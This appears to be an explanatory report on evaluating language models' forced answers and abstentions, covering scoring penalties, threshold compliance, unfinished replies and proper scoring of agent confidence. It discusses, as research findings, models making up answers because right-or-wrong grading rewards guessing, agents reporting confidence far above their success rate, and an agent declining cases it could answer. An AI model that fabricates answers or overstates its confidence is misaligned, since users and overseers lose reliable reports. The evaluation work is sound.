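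*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models rank values the same way in the abstract as they do when choosing what to do. The models compared pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. When both parts allowed only two answers, Llama-3.1-405B's two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. In a second version of the abstract comparisons, the model could also call two values equal or say that the choice depends. With those replies left out of the ranking, the correlation with its forced choices in the dilemmas rose to about 0.7.

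Llama's stated preferences thus predicted its behaviour much better when it wasn't forced to choose. Many of the forced comparisons had probably added noise. Across the models, between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract comparisons ended in "equal" or "depends" when those options were available. These answers don't always indicate indecision, since whether truthfulness should outweigh privacy depends on the case. When the dilemmas also offered these options, many models used them so often that too few choices remained for a meaningful ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

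In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted a model's measured preferences by more than 5 percentage points. Forcing an answer evidently doesn't always distort a model's average leaning, but this result doesn't show how firm any single choice was.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that forced comparisons hide two kinds of indecision in people. One is conflict, as when someone must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. The other is indifference, as in a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A forced answer looks the same whether it comes from conflict, indifference or a firm preference. They examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision,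 such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20.

They then simulated people who were sometimes undecided but had to answer, and had a learning program estimate how much each person cared about five features of the candidates. When undecided, some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that favoured one candidate over the other, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were usually still good, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but in the worst case they lost between 17% and 39%.

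This simulation shows a weakness in using stability to tell a judgement from a guess. Repeating a question would reveal the people who tossed a coin, because their answers would vary. The others always resolve their indecision the same way, so their answers would look as stable as firm preferences. The answers of a language model with a fixed tie-breaking habit would also look stable.

Offering models a way to avoid choosing might expose indecision, but they don't always use it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models the option of flipping a coin between two patients, and they chose it far less often than people did. We can't tell from this whether the models had firm preferences or whether they tend to pick a patient even when the considerations are balanced. A stable forced choice is good evidence of how the model will answer that kind of question again, but an evaluator needs a separate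 run to find out whether it would take a side when free to decline.

### Why one answer is rarely enough

Most of these tests describe a group of answers and can't show whether a single correct answer was a judgement or a guess. GPT-5 mini was right on about 86 of every 436 forced answers under I-CALM. It may have had the information to answer those 86 and none for the rest, or it may have had a 20% chance of being right on each question.

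An evaluator can learn more about one case by repeating it, for example by running the chest-pain dialogue 50 times with the detail about leaning forward and 50 times without it. If "pericarditis" appears in 45 runs with the detail and 5 without it, the model's diagnosis of this patient depends on that detail. But one patient has only one correct diagnosis, so the runs can't show that the model beats chance at diagnosing patients. They also can't establish whether the reply in the original transcript was typical.

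One correct answer is enough to show a judgement if it is too specific to get right by luck. An example is a car's full number plate, if the agent could only have got it from the evidence. With only four options, even a strict check lets some guesses through. If a model guessed between two diagnoses on 400 cases, about 25 cases would pass all four comparisons in the check from *CDEG*.

### A test plan for an agent that questions a witness

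Suppose an agent questions a witness to a road accident and must say which of four delivery vans was involved. The witness is a program that holds eight facts, such as the van's colour, the direction it turned and whether it had a ladder on the roof, and gives a fixed reply when the agent asks about one of them.

The evaluator writes 240 cases. In 200 of them, the eight facts fit only one van, and one fact is decisive. Without that fact, two vans fit equally well, and reversing it would point to the other van. In the remaining 40 cases, the eight facts fit two vans equally well, so the agent can't expect to score better than 50% by reasoning from them. If it scores well above that, something else in the materials reveals the answer, perhaps the position of the correct van in the list.

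The agent may ask up to six questions. Its last turn must be a final reply, as in the questioning loop of *When and What to Ask* (2026), but here that reply may be "cannot tell". The harness records empty or unreadable replies separately.

The harness then copies every conversation and adds this order to the copy: "Name one van now. You may not decline or ask another question." The order contains no encouragement and avoids the word "guess", since either might affect accuracy. Some of the conversations already ended in an answer, and copying these too shows how often the order alone changes the answer. The harness can also copy the conversation after each turn and add the order there, to find out when an answer first appeared. *BayesBench* (2026) measures changing beliefs in a similar way, with a question that is never added to the real conversation.

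For each case the agent declined, the harness makes further copies, each with one change.

| Change | Expected from a judgement | Expected from a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the interview, keep the order | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Reverse the decisive reply | The answer moves to the other matching van | The answer stays put or moves at random |
| List the vans in a different order | The same van | Often the same position in the list |
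| Reword the order, and repeat the original five times | Nearly always the same van | Scattered answers, or one default |

In one more copy, the harness asks the agent to look again and still accepts "cannot tell", as a control for the second attempt.

In a hypothetical run, the agent voluntarily answers 120 of the 200 solvable cases and gets 102 right. It declines the other 80 and gets 36 of them right when ordered to answer. ECR is 44/62, or 0.71, CAR is 102/138, or 0.74, and J is 0.45. Forced accuracy is 45%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Without the interview, the agent gets 21 of the 80 right, so the interview evidently helped.

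The evaluator should then divide the 80 declined cases by whether the agent had asked about the decisive fact. Suppose it had asked in 50 cases, and its forced answer was right in 27 of them. When the harness reverses the decisive reply, 22 of those 27 answers change to the van that now fits. Blind guessing would be right both before and after the change in only about three of the 50 cases. As a group, these answers show judgement, and the agent was too cautious when it declined.

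In the other 30 cases, the agent never asked about the decisive fact. It was right in nine of them, or 30%, which is close to blind guessing. An agent whose questions had ruled out two of the vans would have been right about half the time. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 48%, so the agent may have had partial knowledge. To find out, the evaluator would have to write more cases in which the decisive fact is easy to overlook.

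## How should forced answers be scored and reported?

Two models can have the same accuracy when they must answer every question, yet make very different numbers of errors when they can decline. Suppose both are given the same 100 questions. When allowed to decline, Model A answers 60 and gets 48 right. When forced to answer the other 40, it gets 10 right. Model B answers all 100 without being forced and gets 58 right. Forced accuracy is 58% for both, but when they can decline, Model A makes 12 errors and Model B makes 42.

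If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point and an abstention earns nothing, then on voluntary answers alone, A scores 48 − 12 = 36 and B scores 58 − 42 = 16. Changing the penalty for an error can change the ranking.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 58 |
| 1/3 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | −68 |
| 9 | −60 | −320 |

B scores higher if errors carry no penalty, because it answers more questions. With a penalty of nine points per error, both models score below the zero they would have got by declining every question.

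A simple rule gives the point at which answering starts to pay. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns $t$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from answering and $t$ from abstaining, so answering pays only when $p > t$. If instead an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$, answering pays when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

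The two schemes therefore favour the same decisions when $t = L/(1+L)$. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

In the example, the models tie when the penalty for an error is one-third of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. This is also A's forced accuracy on the questions it declined (10 out of 40). A would have scored higher by volunteering all 40 guesses if the penalty were smaller, but it was right to decline those questions as a group if the penalty were larger.

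### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Plain right-or-wrong grading sets $t$ at zero, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why models still make up answers. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a change that makes a model abstain more often can appear to make it worse. Of ten influential evaluations the researchers examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

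In their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the models' ranking depends on abstention.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, abstention forbidden | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, abstention forbidden | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

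When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracted a point, GPT-5 mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the prompt forbids abstention, GPT-5 mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining more often rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

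Requiring models to answer made the comparison of their knowledge fairer, but few users would want the extra answers. Under this requirement, GPT-5 mini gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Assuming its voluntary answers didn't change, about 9% of its forced answers were right, compared with 43% of its voluntary ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". They tested how this affects the usefulness of a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The test used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, and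 Grok 4's average rose from 0.22 to 0.26 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the prompt forbade abstention. But in that condition, when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two percentage points therefore came from a second attempt and don't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

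Stating the rule has its own drawback, which the researchers acknowledge. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test with a stated rule measures whether a model can adapt to given stakes, but not how well it judges the stakes of an ordinary request.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A stated rule is useful only if models apply it, and small open models mostly don't. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of such models: four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The prompt used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain below a given probability of being right and states the credit for abstaining. A second format added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention on 500 factual questions.

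| Stated threshold | Abstained, without the added line | Abstained, with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold with the added line might have concluded that the models were highly sensitive to the stakes.

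With the line, abstention was already so high that it could not rise much further, but that can't be the whole explanation. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and their rates also rose by at most 3.4 points between the same two thresholds.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that applies the rule to fixed beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%. Random variation could explain some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

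To check whether the models failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right, the study showed each model its own earlier answer, stated how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers in the format with the added line, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

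More capable models do respond at least partly to the threshold. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as it rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still gave so many wrong answers that all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

An evaluator can apply the abstention rule after the model answers, rather than rely on the model to apply it. In one part of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the prompt forbade abstention, so the model answered every question. The study then asked the same model, in a new conversation, whether each answer was correct. It used questions with known answers to convert each reply into a probability, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold.

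| Threshold | Share of answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, as it should, and the forced answers are the candidates to keep or decline. But the method depends on a good way to convert the model's reply to a probability. In the study, when a conversion learned on TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, the answers kept at the 75% threshold scored worse than declining every question. An evaluator who uses this method on a new subject therefore needs some labelled questions from that subject.

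Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, also applied thresholds from outside the models, using the probabilities that models assigned to the words of their answers. They scored the results with no penalty for errors ("Exam Odds"), with a penalty equal to the reward for a right answer ("Jeopardy Odds"), and with a much larger penalty. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers and raised the models' confidence in them.

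According to The Decoder's *AI systems develop a sense of their own limitations with more time*, the experiment tested DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B on 30 competition mathematics problems. The two did about equally well under standard conditions, but DeepSeek R1-32B did clearly better when the confidence requirement was stricter. With only 30 problems, a single answer moves accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so I would trust the method more than this ranking. Jurayj and colleagues recommend reporting scores under both Exam Odds and Jeopardy Odds. An evaluator who has saved the answers and confidence figures can compute both from the same runs.

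### Missing answers as a separate outcome

None of these scores clearly covers a run that ends with neither an answer nor an abstention. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) puts such runs in their own category. The study had ten models answer 2,787 competition mathematics questions ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. One question asked for the smallest odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, which is 97. Qwen3-8B found it in one reply after 1,478 tokens. In another it made an arithmetic error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens, and in a third it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit.

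The researchers analyse such replies with a competing-risks model. Medical statisticians use these models when patients can die of different causes and some are still alive when the study ends. Here, finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one are the competing events. For any token budget $B$,

$$P_{\text{right}}(B) + P_{\text{wrong}}(B) + P_{\text{unfinished}}(B) = 1.$$

The model estimates how fast unfinished replies turn into right and wrong answers at each length. A reply that reaches the limit counts as unfinished up to that point, and the researchers don't assume how it would have turned out. The fitted model then gives the probabilities that a reply is right, wrong or unfinished for any budget up to the limit.

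Results from two of the models show why the third category matters. Each model gave 13,870 replies to the 1,387 questions that Jiang and colleagues set aside for evaluation.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B get nearly the same share of questions right, but Qwen3 14B usually fails by giving a wrong answer and Qwen3.5 9B by running out of tokens. If a wrong answer loses one point and an unfinished reply loses none, Qwen3.5 9B leads by about 10.5 points per 100 questions. If an unfinished reply counts as wrong, its lead shrinks to 1.7 points. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the rule used for scoring unfinished replies.

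An evaluator also can't assume that unfinished replies would have been as accurate as finished ones. Hard questions probably take longer, and in the fitted model, Qwen3 replies that are still running late in the budget become more likely to finish wrong than right. It is safer to report a range. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy is 88.2% if all its unfinished replies would have been wrong and 97.9% if all would have been right. For Qwen3 14B, the range is only 87.3% to 88.3%.

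If the harness requires an answer at the token limit, that answer should count as forced, because the model had not stopped on its own. A dialogue test also needs a fourth category for abstentions.

### Scoring confidence over several turns

Some agents report after every turn how likely they are to succeed, and an evaluator may want to score those reports as well as the final answer. A proper scoring rule is one under which an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is a common example. If the agent reports $F$ and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the penalty is $(F-Y)^2$. When the true chance of success is $q$, the expected penalty is

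$$q(1-F)^2 + (1-q)F^2 = (F-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is lowest when $F = q$. For an agent with a 40% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.24 if it reports 0.4 and 0.49 if it reports 0.9.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend this to a whole run by scoring the report at every step against the final outcome and taking a weighted sum:

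$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y).$$

Here $S$ is any proper score and the positive weights $w_t$ are fixed in advance. Their usual weights favour early steps. In a three-step run, for example, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. They prove that an agent gets the best expected total only by reporting the true probability at every step. If the reports were averaged first and the average scored, an agent could gain by misreporting at individual steps.

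One test of the score used 201 customer-service runs by Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidence was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. A standard statistical adjustment then mapped these figures to more realistic probabilities. The adjustment hardly changed a common ranking measure, the chance that a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one. But the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, improved by 5.67. Before the adjustment, the agent's reports scored far worse than always giving the average success rate, and afterwards they scored only 0.008 better than that baseline.

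The stated confidence was thus almost useless for predicting which runs would succeed, and it was also far too high. The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of score, since the log score's penalty for being certain and wrong has no upper limit. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so the Brier score is easier to interpret when models often report 100%.

Runs that hit a limit also complicate scoring. In a simulated online shop, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 of 500 runs because they ended when the agent's output was unreadable. Of the remaining 308, 145 had reached the step limit with no known outcome. Unlike a step limit fixed in advance, unreadable output may be related to how badly a run was going.

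The average log score of the adjusted confidence was −0.816 on the 163 completed runs. Counting the 145 stopped runs as failures improved it to −0.657. The score improved because low confidence scores well when a run counts as a failure, not because the agent performed better. For another confidence measure, which was usually above 0.5, the same change made the score 2.07 worse.

Ordering the agent to buy something at the step limit would give most of those runs a real outcome. The evaluator would then have to specify what the confidence figure refers to. After two turns, a doctor model may have a 20% chance of naming the right disease if ordered to answer at once and an 80% chance of naming it by turn ten, so it could honestly report either figure. An evaluator who forces answers at each turn on a copy of the conversation should ask for the chance that an immediate answer is right, and score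 that figure against the answer given on that copy.

### When forced accuracy should be the headline

Forced accuracy is the right main figure when someone has to act on the model's best guess, like a paramedic who must choose between two hospitals. It is also right for measuring how much a model knows, as in the comparison of GPT-5 mini and o4-mini.

Forced accuracy is misleading when the system in use may decline to answer. Suppose a clinic sends every case that a model declines to a specialist, who gets 90% of them right. Out of 100 cases, Model A declines 40 and gets 48 of the rest right. The specialist gets another 36 right, for a total of 84. Model B never declines and gets 58 right. The two models have the same forced accuracy, but J, which measures how well a model chooses which cases to decline, is 0.54 for A and 0 for B. The clinic also needs to know how often the model declines,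 because it might not be able to afford a specialist for 40 cases in every 100.

No single score can suit both the paramedic and the clinic, because they weigh errors and abstentions differently. Publishing the counts lets readers apply their own weights. A reader can work out every score in the opening table from A's 48 right and 12 wrong voluntary answers and its 10 right and 30 wrong forced ones, but not from the 58% figure alone.

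The counts themselves depend on how the grader recognises an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a grading model that read whole replies classed 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for set phrases in the first sentence found 1%. Evaluators should therefore publish the grading rule along with the following:

- the exact wording of the order, and of any earlier permission to decline or stated scoring rule
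- what triggered the order, such as an abstention or a turn limit, and whether the model knew about the limit in advance
- the share of questions the model answered only after the order
- accuracy on voluntary and forced answers separately, with the counts
- the chance level and how they calculated it, preferably with the model's accuracy when it doesn't see the dialogue
- the number of missing answers, separate from wrong answers and abstentions, with the reason each of those runs ended
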